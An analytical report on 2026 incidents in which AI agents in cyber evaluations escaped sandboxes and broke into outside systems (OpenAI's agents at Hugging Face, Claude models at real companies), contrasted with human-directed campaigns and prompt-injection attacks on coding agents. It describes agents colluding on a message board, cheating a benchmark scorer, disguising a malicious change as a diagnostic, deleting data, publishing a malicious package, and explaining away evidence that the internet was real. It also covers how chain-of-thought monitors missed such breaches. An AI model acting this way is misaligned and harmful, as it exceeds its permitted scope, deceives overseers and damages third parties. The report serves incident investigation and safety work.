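Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so three people could not have read them in six days. The researchers gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents often managed large teams of other agents. The model searched every transcript twelve times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as attempts to warn a human. It explained each example it found and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Other agents studied and summarised the most important examples, along with some random ones. The researchers then checked selected passages by hand. The agents' analyses alone came to well over a thousand pages.

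The analysts made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time. One left out a large amount of data when it drew a chart. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers expect there are more such errors, and believe a reasonable human with enough time would have avoided most of them.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also an odd choice of analyst because about 5 per cent of the agents involved in the attack ran on it. The researchers did not catch it lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied. They also worried that reading about agents that colluded might make the model more likely to collude.

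They did see a subtler bias. The model tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. For example, when an agent opened the draft pull request in Hugging Face's private code, it described its malicious change as a harmless diagnostic test. The analyst that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this description was deceptive. A second analyst suggested that the first might even have exaggerated the problem, since the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

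These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. When the researchers quote an agent acknowledging that an action was outside its task, the quotation is evidence however the analyst interpreted it. But the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans depends on the analyst having recognised deception. If it interpreted the agents' reasoning too charitably, it undercounted these attempts. A model from another developer would have been a useful check. Hugging Face, at least, had analysed its logs with a model that had no part in the attack.

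About 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack ran on OpenAI's internal research model, which the researchers could not use. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, a reasonable precaution with a model that had just broken into two companies, and told the researchers that its own staff researchers had no access either. This prevented them from replaying the incident with altered evidence, as Anthropic had done with its own. Although they could establish what the agents wrote and did, they could not test what would have made the agents behave differently.

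### Whether the inquiry was independent enough

OpenAI arguably had too much control over an inquiry into its own incident. It set the dates, agreed the questions and supplied the data, the interviewees and the analyst. It could also remove any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the scope and terms.

OpenAI used this right. The researchers' private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the published version, so the researchers had to paraphrase others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model, citing intellectual property. It commented on several drafts, and the researchers made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

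METR and Redwood had some protection against misleading redactions by OpenAI. They could open their report by stating whether OpenAI had removed anything important without letting them describe what was missing. They wrote that, apart from the omissions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and found the company forthcoming. Wijk and colleagues call the arrangement "an excellent precedent for independent investigation of misalignment incidents".

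METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They write that this pressure affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stand by their substantive claims.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much the wording changed as a result. The check on the transcripts is reassuring, though, because the researchers reported a result that was awkward for OpenAI and got better data by doing so. Their account of what the agents did deserves a good deal of trust, but the agreement left them with little to report about OpenAI's own conduct.

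METR's proposal of 28 July gives a standard for comparison. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. Investigators would first establish what the agents did and why, then look for the cause in the agents' training. They would check whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause.

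| Access that METR proposed | Access in the OpenAI inquiry |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, for analysis; no access to the internal research model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to recreate the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, covering a bit over 90 per cent of activity on the main message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
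| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | None; the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |
| For the most thorough investigations, retraining without parts of the data to see what changes | None, for the same reason |

The last two kinds of access matter most for finding the cause. If a search showed that agents had often broken out of their sandboxes during training and received high scores for it, that would point to the rewards as a cause. Investigators could then retrain a model without those episodes to test whether they had made a difference. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but suggests that a narrower one could give the public the basic facts sooner. The inquiry at OpenAI was the narrower kind. When it ended, OpenAI was still reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents during training and evaluation, which the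 agreement had barred the outside researchers from examining.

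## How do break-ins directed by people differ?

When Hugging Face first disclosed its breach, it suspected that an outsider was misusing a language model. People had already carried out such attacks. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered an espionage campaign whose operators had used Claude Code, its coding agent, against about 30 organisations.

### An espionage campaign run through Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

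The operators built a framework around Claude Code. A person entered a target, and the framework divided the attack into small technical jobs that each looked legitimate on their own, then gave them to separate instances of Claude. The operators also told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and that it was helping to test defences. Claude therefore had a plausible explanation for each job and could not see the whole attack. This was misuse because it was the operators who intended to break in.

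Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, at times performing several operations per second. People decided when to move from reconnaissance to attack, whether to use stolen credentials to go further into a network, and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. These figures measure labour, which is a poor guide to control because a person can decide within minutes whether an attack goes ahead.

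The estimate also seems to leave out much of the preparation. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that people built the framework and that this was the hardest part. He thought the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without AI. The operators also had to check Claude's results because Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have credentials that did not work.

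Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders look for the same attacker. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* makes the same criticism. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared these traces privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, wrote that outsiders still couldn't tell which tasks AI had really accelerated or how often people had to intervene. Dan Tentler, a security company founder quoted in heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, doubted that the attackers could get so much more out of the models than everyone else does.

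These critics' doubts don't weaken the case for misuse, because if Claude did less than Anthropic claims, people did more. The attribution to China is less certain. Klein cited overlaps with earlier Chinese operations, targets that would suit China's security ministry, and activity that kept to office hours and stopped on weekends, but said he could not reveal all the evidence. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use a closely watched American model when it could build its own. She suggested that the group wanted Anthropic to notice. Outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for much of this, but the evidence that somebody was giving Claude orders is strong, since Anthropic could see its model's side of the operation.

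### The hackerbot-claw attacks on code repositories

In late February 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began attacking public code repositories. Its profile described it as an "autonomous security research agent" running on Claude Opus 4.5. It looked for repositories whose automated workflows would run a stranger's code with credentials that could change the project. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper report in *When an AI agent came knocking* that it opened 16 pull requests and two issues (public bug reports or requests) across nine repositories between 27 February and 2 March.

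The three authors work at Datadog, one of the companies attacked. The attacker's first command ran on Datadog's system 17 seconds after the pull request opened, slightly before the company's AI code reviewer raised an alert. That command failed, but a second attempt 18 minutes later worked. Datadog had restricted what its workflows could do to the main code, so the attacker could only add a harmless change on a side branch.

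The attacker did much more damage to Trivy, a widely used program that scans software for security flaws. The attacker stole a token that worked across repositories belonging to Aqua Security, Trivy's owner, and used it to make the Trivy repository private, delete 97 releases and publish a malicious version of Trivy's extension for code editors.

The first reports described the attacker as a machine acting alone. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, called it "an autonomous bot", and Robinson (2026), in the security advisory *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, called the attacks "an autonomous attack campaign". Two days after Sharma's report, Cohen (2026), in *Hackerbot-Claw*, concluded that a person had used a language model "as an execution layer" and that the autonomous persona was partly a cover story.

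Cohen accepts that the attack was heavily automated. Only 11 seconds passed between the account copying one target's code and sending its first change. His case for a human operator rests on other traces:

- Every target was a prominent project with a suitable weakness.
- About half an hour after the Trivy theft, the account began updating its public profile every five hours instead of every 30 minutes, which made it less conspicuous.
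- Someone had started ten of the profile's 69 automated runs manually, in four sessions that fell into two regular daily periods.
- Someone had registered a related web domain three weeks before creating the GitHub account.

The first two traces are weak evidence, because a capable agent could also choose prominent targets and try to attract less attention. An agent with access to the account could have started the manual runs too. The early domain is stronger evidence because it suggests that planning began before the account existed.

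BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* adds to the evidence of planning. A throwaway account of that name attacked Trivy about five hours before hackerbot-claw's campaign began, and a Trivy maintainer thought the two were likely the same attacker. The account had tried a similar attack on a test repository a month earlier, though that repository may have been a training exercise and the attempt innocent practice. Together, the evidence makes a human operator likely, but it is circumstantial.

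### Turning someone else's agent

The operators of GTG-1002 instructed an agent they were using themselves. An attacker can also use prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a web page, file or message that another person's agent will read. This can work because a language model receives both its user's instructions and the material it is working on as text, and may treat instructions in the material as if they came from the user.

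Hackerbot-claw also tried this on ambient-code, a project that used Claude Code to review pull requests. It replaced the project's file of standing instructions for Claude Code with instructions to deface the project's front page and post a fake approval. Claude Code detected the attack within 82 seconds and refused, then refused a subtler version 12 minutes later. Sharma points out that the workflow also prevented Claude Code from editing files, so it could not have changed the front page even if it had obeyed.

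At Datadog, where a Claude agent sorts issues automatically, the attacker planted instructions in two issues. Both asked for a short story about hackerbot-claw, and one also told the agent to put a hackerbot-claw label on every open issue. The agent ignored all of these instructions.

These four failures are weak evidence that the models were safe. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts has a 21.7 per cent chance of at least one successful injection against Claude Opus 4.6. If the attempts were independent, that would be about one success in 400 attempts. For Sonnet 4.5, an earlier and cheaper model, the chance over 100 attempts is 40.7 per cent. An attacker who can try many repositories at little cost can succeed even if each attempt is unlikely to work.

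Malicious software can also take over an agent directly. On 26 August 2025 attackers used a stolen publishing token to release malicious versions of Nx, a software build tool with more than four million weekly downloads. *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's own account by Strumpflohner, reports that these versions were available for four hours, while Kurmi (2025) puts the exposure at just over five. The malware searched developers' computers for credentials and started any AI assistants it found there, including Claude and Gemini, telling them to help. It then posted what it had stolen to more than 1,400 public GitHub repositories, according to TAG Security's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack Leading to Credentials Leak*.

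Bar and McCarthy, two researchers quoted in *NPM Ecosystem Suffers Two AI-Enabled Credential Stealing Supply Chain Attacks*, found that the AI part of the attack worked in hundreds of cases, although the assistants' safeguards sometimes stopped it. The report is a second-hand summary, so the figure warrants some caution.

The malicious Trivy extension used a similar method. OSV's *MAL-2026-2230* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, records that the extension tried to run developers' AI tools with a prompt to gather sensitive information. According to Cohen, the extension turned off the tools' permission checks, and one version of the prompt presented the theft as a compulsory legal investigation. A later version would have created public repositories for the stolen data, but Cohen found none, so it may have had no victims.

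In all these attacks, whoever wrote the planted text or the malware intended the break-in. The agent's owner wanted an ordinary review or a working assistant, and was often the victim. Owners can still be careless, for example by giving an agent that reads strangers' messages more access than it needs. The Nx attack also began with a faulty workflow. Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware in the Nx Malicious Package* (2025) reports that Claude Code probably wrote it. If so, one agent's mistake helped attackers take over many others, and the case involves both misconfiguration and misuse.

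### Testing the Hugging Face breach for human direction

If a person had directed OpenAI's agents against Hugging Face, the breach should resemble GTG-1002 or hackerbot-claw in more than technique.

| Possible mark of human direction | GTG-1002 | hackerbot-claw | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of target | Operators entered each target | An operator probably chose prominent projects | Agents chose it while looking for information about their test's scorer |
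| Infrastructure | A purpose-built attack framework | A web domain registered weeks ahead | OpenAI's test harness, plus outside machines and accounts that the agents found |
| Decisions during the attack | Operators approved the main steps | An operator probably adjusted the plan | Agents gave each other assignments |
| Payment | None reported; the aim was intelligence | Requests for cryptocurrency, which brought in nothing | OpenAI supplied the computing power for a test |
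| Use of stolen data | Sorted by intelligence value | Used to take over Trivy and publish malware | Used to go deeper and to study the scorer |

Payment is a poor test of whether a person directed a break-in. Money that investigators could trace to a person would be strong evidence, but a lack of money shows little. Spies don't need a ransom, and hackerbot-claw's empty wallets could be the result of a failed fundraiser or a joke.

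The infrastructure at OpenAI is harder to interpret, because OpenAI, like GTG-1002, had deliberately set capable models to work on hacking. But the agents had to improvise their base outside the company. Someone planning to attack Hugging Face would probably have prepared a base in advance, as hackerbot-claw's operator seems to have done.

The agents also followed instructions on the message board that OpenAI had not written. Investigators traced nearly all the messages they sampled there to other agents in the test, so the instructions probably came from those agents rather than from somebody trying to hijack them. One agent's text can redirect another in much the same way as a planted message.

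How the agents used the stolen data is the strongest evidence against a human director. An outsider who wanted Hugging Face's secrets would have had little reason to care how ExploitGym's scorer worked, yet that was mainly what the agents wanted from the company. A director could have used that interest as cover, but would have had to maintain the pretence in the private reasoning of hundreds of agents. The transcripts have gaps and can't rule out every hidden instruction, but the agents' turn to Hugging Face can be explained from them without assuming one.

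### Why victims cannot tell at first

The requests, commands and stolen credentials that a victim sees can look the same whether a person ordered the attack or an agent chose it. High speed suggests that a machine is doing the work, but a person may still be giving the orders, as with GTG-1002. A victim also cannot rely on what the attacker claims to be. Hackerbot-claw advertised its autonomy, but a human attacker might well make the same claim to shift the blame to a machine.

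The owner of the attacked repository usually doesn't have the evidence that would show whether a person directed the break-in. The operator has the instructions, and the model's developer may have records of the account and the agent's output. This is why Anthropic could investigate GTG-1002 and notify affected organisations, though it could see only the use of its own model. If attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines, the developer has no such records, and investigators may have to rely on traces like the ones Cohen collected.

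Victims can begin to contain an attack without knowing who is behind it. Datadog first asked which secrets the exploited workflow could reach, what its token allowed, and whether the attacker could overwrite code. The answers would have been the same if an agent had acted alone.

Victims of a break-in directed by a person have to consider whether the attacker will come back. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) reports that the company replaced Trivy's credentials on 1 March but missed some. On 19 March an attacker used the remaining access to publish a version of Trivy that stole its users' credentials. The malware contained the name of TeamPCP, a known hacking group. Aqua Security considers that attribution plausible, though the label could be false, and it does not establish who ran hackerbot-claw. OpenAI could stop its agents once it recognised them,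 but a victim cannot stop a person who keeps a stolen key, so it is safer to assume that someone still has it until the evidence shows otherwise.

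## How much did faulty setup contribute to the Hugging Face breach?

OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in a hacking test, connected them to one server that could reach the internet, and gave many of them tasks that probably had no solution. Those who blame the breach mainly on misconfiguration can argue from these facts that in a better-built test, the agents would have failed some tasks without breaking into anyone's systems.

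### The case against the setup

OpenAI wanted each agent to work alone and offline. The package server undermined both aims, because JFrog had not designed it to keep users apart and it could fetch material from the internet for them. In May agents began leaving each other notes on it, using the credential OpenAI had given them for downloading packages. OpenAI reports that they didn't need to exploit any software flaw to do this. On 26 June agents used the same shared credential as their first step towards administrator rights over the server.

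OpenAI had also set up the benchmark in a way that helped the agents cheat. ExploitGym calculates its flags from details of the task and a starting value called a seed. OpenAI seems to have kept the default seed, since Wijk and colleagues report that one agent extracted a real flag and found that it matched the flag calculated with the default. In the published design of *ExploitGym*, a second agent reads the transcript to check that the exploit used the named flaw. OpenAI left this check out, but the agents had read the paper and still looked for information about the check.

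Some of OpenAI's agents also had budgets large enough to work for several days, whereas the benchmark's developers stopped each run after two hours in their main experiments. OpenAI found that the longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and join the message board.

OpenAI chose most of this setup deliberately. It had decided that agents should share the server and that many of them should share a credential, so an engineer who compared the settings with the plan would have found that they matched. "Misconfiguration" therefore fits only in the sense that the plan gave the agents too much access.

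### Software flaws that no configuration check would have shown

The agents also relied on zero-days, flaws unknown to a program's maker. Willison points out that JFrog's release notes for a later version of the package server list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI staff, though the agents may not have used all eight against Hugging Face. In the June takeover, the server accepted a forged token and returned a genuine one with administrator rights. Giving each agent its own credential would probably not have prevented this, because the attack would presumably have worked just as well with an individual credential.

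These flaws make the breach look somewhat more like an accident. Nobody at OpenAI could have listed them in advance, but the company was testing how well its models exploit real software, and the package server was real software that the models could reach. It would have been prudent to assume that the server had flaws and that the agents would find some. By July OpenAI hardly needed to assume this, because agents had first reached the internet through the server on 26 May, although OpenAI says the July escape used a different flaw.

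A routine check could have caught one weakness, an already public Linux flaw that agents used to break into more of OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July. The attack on Hugging Face was over by then.

### Tasks that no model had solved

According to OpenAI, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22 per cent) have never received a correct answer from any model. Yet 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among these 198.

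The two figures together show how much more often the unsolved tasks came up. Call the number of different tasks discussed N. Then agents discussed 0.93N of the 198 unsolved tasks and 0.07N of the 700 solved ones. Dividing the first rate by the second gives

(0.93N ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07N ÷ 700) ≈ 47.

An unsolved task was thus about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Because OpenAI rounded the 93 per cent figure, the true ratio could be from about 44 to 51.

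This is a very strong association, but it doesn't prove that unsolvable tasks caused the agents to cheat. An agent that cannot solve its task keeps working after one with an easier task would have finished, so it has much longer to come across the message board. That extra time, rather than frustration with the task, may explain some of the difference. The ratio also counts tasks, not agents, so one talkative agent could put a task on the list.

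An unsolved task was also not enough to send an agent to the board. If OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents and spread them evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 agents had unsolved tasks, but only about 1,200 agents joined the main board. Many of the others may have run out of budget before joining.

Some of the 198 unsolved tasks may be very hard rather than impossible. But the benchmark's developers think that more than 198 are impossible. They told abstatisticalconsulting by email that 60 to 70 per cent of the tasks are solvable with the usual security protections switched off, which leaves roughly 270 to 360 that are not. With the protections on, even more would probably be impossible.

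The two counts may differ because OpenAI didn't check how its agents obtained their flags. In the developers' experiments, GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, captured 210 flags but used the named flaw for only 120. If OpenAI counted any correct flag as a solution, some of its 700 "solved" tasks could be impossible to solve in the intended way.

In May, *ExploitGym* had already listed flaws that couldn't be exploited among its limitations and described a few agents that decided their assigned flaw was useless and looked for entirely new ways in. Two of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, so the company could easily have learned that some tasks were impossible and that agents might respond by looking elsewhere, though this doesn't show that the people who ran the July tests had read the paper.

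The same experiments also suggest that the tasks alone were not to blame. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after judging a flaw non-exploitable. OpenAI found that its own models rarely gave up on impossible tasks. The comparison is rough because Claude and Gemini had less time than OpenAI's agents, but it shows that an agent can give up when its task is impossible.

### What OpenAI knew before the restart

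Warning signs had been accumulating for two months before the attack, but OpenAI discovered some of the agents' earlier activity only when it investigated afterwards.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff are known to have noticed or done |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Tried to reach the internet through the package server; left notes there asking for missing files | Nothing reported |
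| 26 May | Reached the internet through the server | Around this time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and some disallowed internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the server; searched the research network for open connections | Responders traced an alert to ExploitGym and the message board, and advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Investigators found an unauthorised user and added software that could run commands; they took the server offline |
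| 6–7 July | Tried three times to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server, and failed | Reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". That is fair for May and June, but in July OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials, removed the shared credential from new research runs, blocked the vulnerable parts of the server and restricted the requests that agents could make. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*, a report on the company's talk at the Black Hat security conference, adds that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. The three failed attempts on 6 July are consistent with that belief.

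The fix didn't last long. The earliest of the new runs that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 21:00 on 7 July, and an agent reached the internet about three hours later, at 00:06 on 8 July.

### Accident or negligence

In July, before most of these warnings were public, Willison (2026) treated the breach as an accident in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. It was an accident in the sense that nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted it, but it is harder to determine whether it happened despite reasonable care.

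OpenAI says in its defence that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or its significance, and that some of the signals look clearer in hindsight. This is partly convincing, because a search for open connections during a hacking test could look like a model doing roughly what its testers had asked, and a few notes about missing files don't suggest an attack on another company.

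But the leaders' ignorance is a better defence against a charge of recklessness than against one of negligence, which also covers risks they should have known about. OpenAI's responders had identified the message board on 27 June. If the people who could have stopped the tests never learned of this, the company's process for passing on warnings was faulty. OpenAI seems to accept this, since it plans to introduce rules for when staff must escalate such behaviour and who may order a pause.

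OpenAI's decision to restart its cyber evaluations is the hardest to defend. On 5 July investigators learned that agents in an isolated test had gained administrator control of the server that was supposed to help isolate them. Two days later OpenAI resumed the evaluations on a rebuilt copy of the same server, and the new runs included the research model that had taken part in the June takeover. OpenAI had fixed the flaw it knew about, but there is little sign that anyone asked why the agents had been looking for flaws or whether they would look for more. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring models' chains of thought, but had mostly used it on coding agents its staff used rather than on research tests like this one.

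On these facts, negligence fits the breach better than accident, at least from 5 July. The case for negligence in May and June is weaker because the warnings were less clear. Recklessness would require evidence that somebody who approved the restart knew another escape was likely. No public document shows that, and the inquiry by Wijk and colleagues did not cover the question. More may emerge from the state investigations. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states have asked it to preserve internal documents. Whether a court would find negligence also depends on what duties OpenAI owed.

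### Weaknesses at the victims

Hugging Face's defences had gaps too. The system that processed datasets could run commands hidden in a dataset's description, outside any sandbox. At least one of its workers also held a credential that led to the company's cluster-management tool, so an attacker who controlled that worker could get much further into the company's systems. Martin Alderson, a commentator quoted in Willison (2026), points out that Hugging Face has an "enormous attack surface" because so many of its services run models and code from strangers. Such a business is harder to secure than one that can refuse unknown files.

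These weaknesses help explain how the agents got in, but they didn't give the agents permission to enter. Only the owner could do that, and Hugging Face had not. The Modal customer's case is less clear because its application required no login, but an agent still had to exploit the application to take control of the container. abstatisticalconsulting similarly argues that the impossible tasks make an attempt to cheat less surprising but don't justify hacking outside websites.

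Better security at Hugging Face could have prevented the breach of its servers, but it would not have protected the Modal customer or the owners of the other accounts that the agents entered. OpenAI's test led to all of these break-ins, though each also depended on a weakness particular to the victim.

### Which fixes would have stopped the breach

Cutting the package server off from the internet is the change most likely to have prevented the breach. OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to connect directly on 9 July, so the server was the weak point. OpenAI could have copied the necessary packages onto a server with no outside connection, although agents would then have lacked any package it had not thought to include. The agents might still have cheated, attacked the server and tampered with their transcripts, but this would have stayed inside OpenAI's systems unless they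 found another way out.

Replacing the shared credential would have achieved less. OpenAI had already removed it from new runs before the July attack, and the agents built a new message board anyway.

Keeping the agents fully apart would have helped more, though perhaps not enough. An agent reached the internet on 8 July, about 16 hours before the first message-board entry that OpenAI has confirmed on the rebuilt server, so the agents didn't need the board to get online. The agent that found the 14 Hugging Face tokens also built the first malicious dataset, and might conceivably have done both alone. But it appears to have searched for tokens because another agent on the board had asked for them. Without the board, hundreds of agents could not have joined in so quickly, and the damage would almost certainly have been smaller.

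Leaving out the tasks that no model had solved would have removed much of the motive. It would also have made the test less useful, because developers want to know when a model first solves a task that earlier models could not. Since some model had solved 7 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board, a few agents would probably have looked for help anyway.

The production classifiers would probably have blocked much of the attack, but they would also have blocked the test. When the benchmark's developers ran GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's default filters on, the filters stopped it before it used any tools in 88.2 per cent of cases, and it made no progress towards an exploit in the rest.

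OpenAI claims that the chain-of-thought monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Nobody outside the company has tested this claim. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and on 27 June responders received one, understood where it came from and let the run continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, and this rule may matter more than the monitoring.

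The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs that began on or after 7 July, so stopping the June run would have helped only if OpenAI had used the pause to find out what the agents were doing and changed the later tests. Postponing the July restart until the agents had no route to the internet would have prevented this breach.

Better isolation would not have changed the agents' willingness to use other people's credentials. On 13 May OpenAI had given an agent in a training run access to the web through an official, controlled channel. The agent could not find a file its task required, so it searched Hugging Face and tried to get the file with a token that one of the site's users had exposed. On 26 May other agents using the same channel found six more exposed tokens and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face. One then set up a relay for web traffic there. OpenAI has found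 no evidence that this activity was connected to the July attack. The missing file was a fault in the task, but the agent on 13 May had not escaped its isolation. Many useful agents need internet access, and a sealed package server would not stop them from using a stranger's token.

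## What happened in the breaches disclosed by Anthropic, Meta and Google?

Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google entered other organisations' systems during hacking tests in 2026. OpenAI's agents had to break out of their sandboxes to reach Hugging Face, but these models reached the internet through a connection left open by mistake. Their tests all involved Irregular, an Israeli company that builds and runs cybersecurity tests for AI developers. The models were supposed to be offline, so these were misconfigurations in the strict sense, whereas OpenAI's setup had largely matched its plan. These cases therefore make it easier to see how much of an agent's conduct a misconfiguration can explain.

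### How Anthropic found breaches that nobody had noticed

Anthropic searched for breaches after OpenAI's announcement of 21 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Staff began the review on 23 July, stopped all cyber evaluations that day, and by the next day had found three incidents, each at a different organisation. On 27 July the company notified Irregular and tried to notify the three organisations. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed an intrusion. The earliest incidents date from April, so at least one had gone undetected for about three months.

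The review also missed a breach from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* notes that the breach went undetected until August despite the company-wide search. Anthropic found it that month while collecting transcripts for METR, in a set of runs the search had overlooked, and disclosed it on 9 September.

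By then Anthropic had searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but it depends on Claude's reading of transcripts from Claude models. In Anthropic's tests, new monitors that read a model's chain of thought missed the Mythos 5 breach because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

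Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had been tightening its monitoring since the spring but had left out evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". For most evaluations, staff ran automated reviews of a sample of transcripts after the tests had finished.

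All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve a flag. Anthropic's prompts told the models that they had no internet access but set no limits on which systems they could attack or where they could look for the flag. In each run, a single agent worked actively for about 10 to 34 hours, so there was nothing like the message board at OpenAI. The models in the three incidents disclosed in July had received their usual safety training, so a lack of that training can't explain what they did.

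### Opus 4.7 and the company with the same name

Irregular had given one fictional target a name that also belonged to a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it. According to Anthropic, the model extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In September, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

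Opus 4.7 worked out in all four runs that the company was real, but this never made it stop. It assumed that the company was a permitted target because it had the right name and was reachable from the exercise network. The assumption had some basis, since Anthropic had told the model to attack a company of that name, had set no limits, and had said that the internet was out of reach. A human tester might also conclude that the client had included a live system in the exercise, but a careful one would look for confirmation before deleting anything. The model almost never questioned its assumption.

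### Mythos 5 and the package on PyPI

In the files of another fictional company, Claude Mythos 5 found instructions for new developers to install a package that did not exist on PyPI, the public index from which programmers install most Python software. If the model registered that name and uploaded malicious code under it, the company's machines would install the code. Anthropic doesn't know whether the designers of the exercise intended this solution but finds it plausible.

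Mythos 5 reached the real internet at about its 30th action and had chosen this plan by the 70th. It then spent most of the session trying to open a PyPI account, which required an email address. It looked for a phone number so that it could get an email address, and it tried to pay for the number by using credentials for online payment processors and searching for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked.

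The model published the package around action 1,400. PyPI's security systems removed it within about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database. The session timed out at action 1,881, while the model was preparing another malicious package.

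Early on, at action 81, Mythos 5 had written that the protection against bots on PyPI's registration page "smells like the REAL internet". It next reasoned that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an attack and unacceptable, but then decided that the internet was probably simulated. Its stated reasons were that it did not recognise the authorities that had issued the sites' security certificates, which were genuine, and that the systems showed a date in 2026. When the security scanners installed its package, Mythos 5 took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

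To test whether the model could have recognised that the system was real, Anthropic showed the results of its actions one at a time to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the attack, the model had clearly reached that conclusion after only three actions, or about 1 per cent. The comparison is a little unfair because Anthropic asked the copies directly whether the evidence looked real, while the original was working on a task. But inattention can explain only part of the gap. The original described what it saw as part of the simulation after 72 per cent of its actions, and did not address whether it was real after the other 27 per cent.

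### Two models whose tasks had broken down

Anthropic's test of an unreleased research model had another fault besides the open connection. The target machine was set to run for only 24 hours and shut down while the model was still working on it. While searching for the target, the model reached the public internet through the exercise's own machines.

Unlike Mythos 5, this model ran experiments to check whether the internet was real. It used about 50,000 tokens and concluded that it was in a sealed replica of the whole internet. A missing well-known public file store and some implausibly fast replies supported this conclusion, but more of the evidence pointed to a real network. The model then scanned roughly 9,000 addresses, mistook its target's neighbours for other contestants' machines, and broke into a company's web application with well-known techniques. It downloaded files and installed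 a remote-control script. Much later it recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped.

In July Anthropic treated this ending as grounds for "cautious optimism", because its most recent model was the one that had stopped. Its later experiments weaken that reading. When Anthropic replayed the run from around the moment of recognition, for up to ten actions at a time, the model stopped in only 5.5 per cent of the replays. If every further ten actions carried the same independent chance, it would take the model about 120 actions to have an even chance of stopping:

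0.945¹² ≈ 0.51

Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent. If instead a model that carries on once tends to keep carrying on, the attack could have continued indefinitely.

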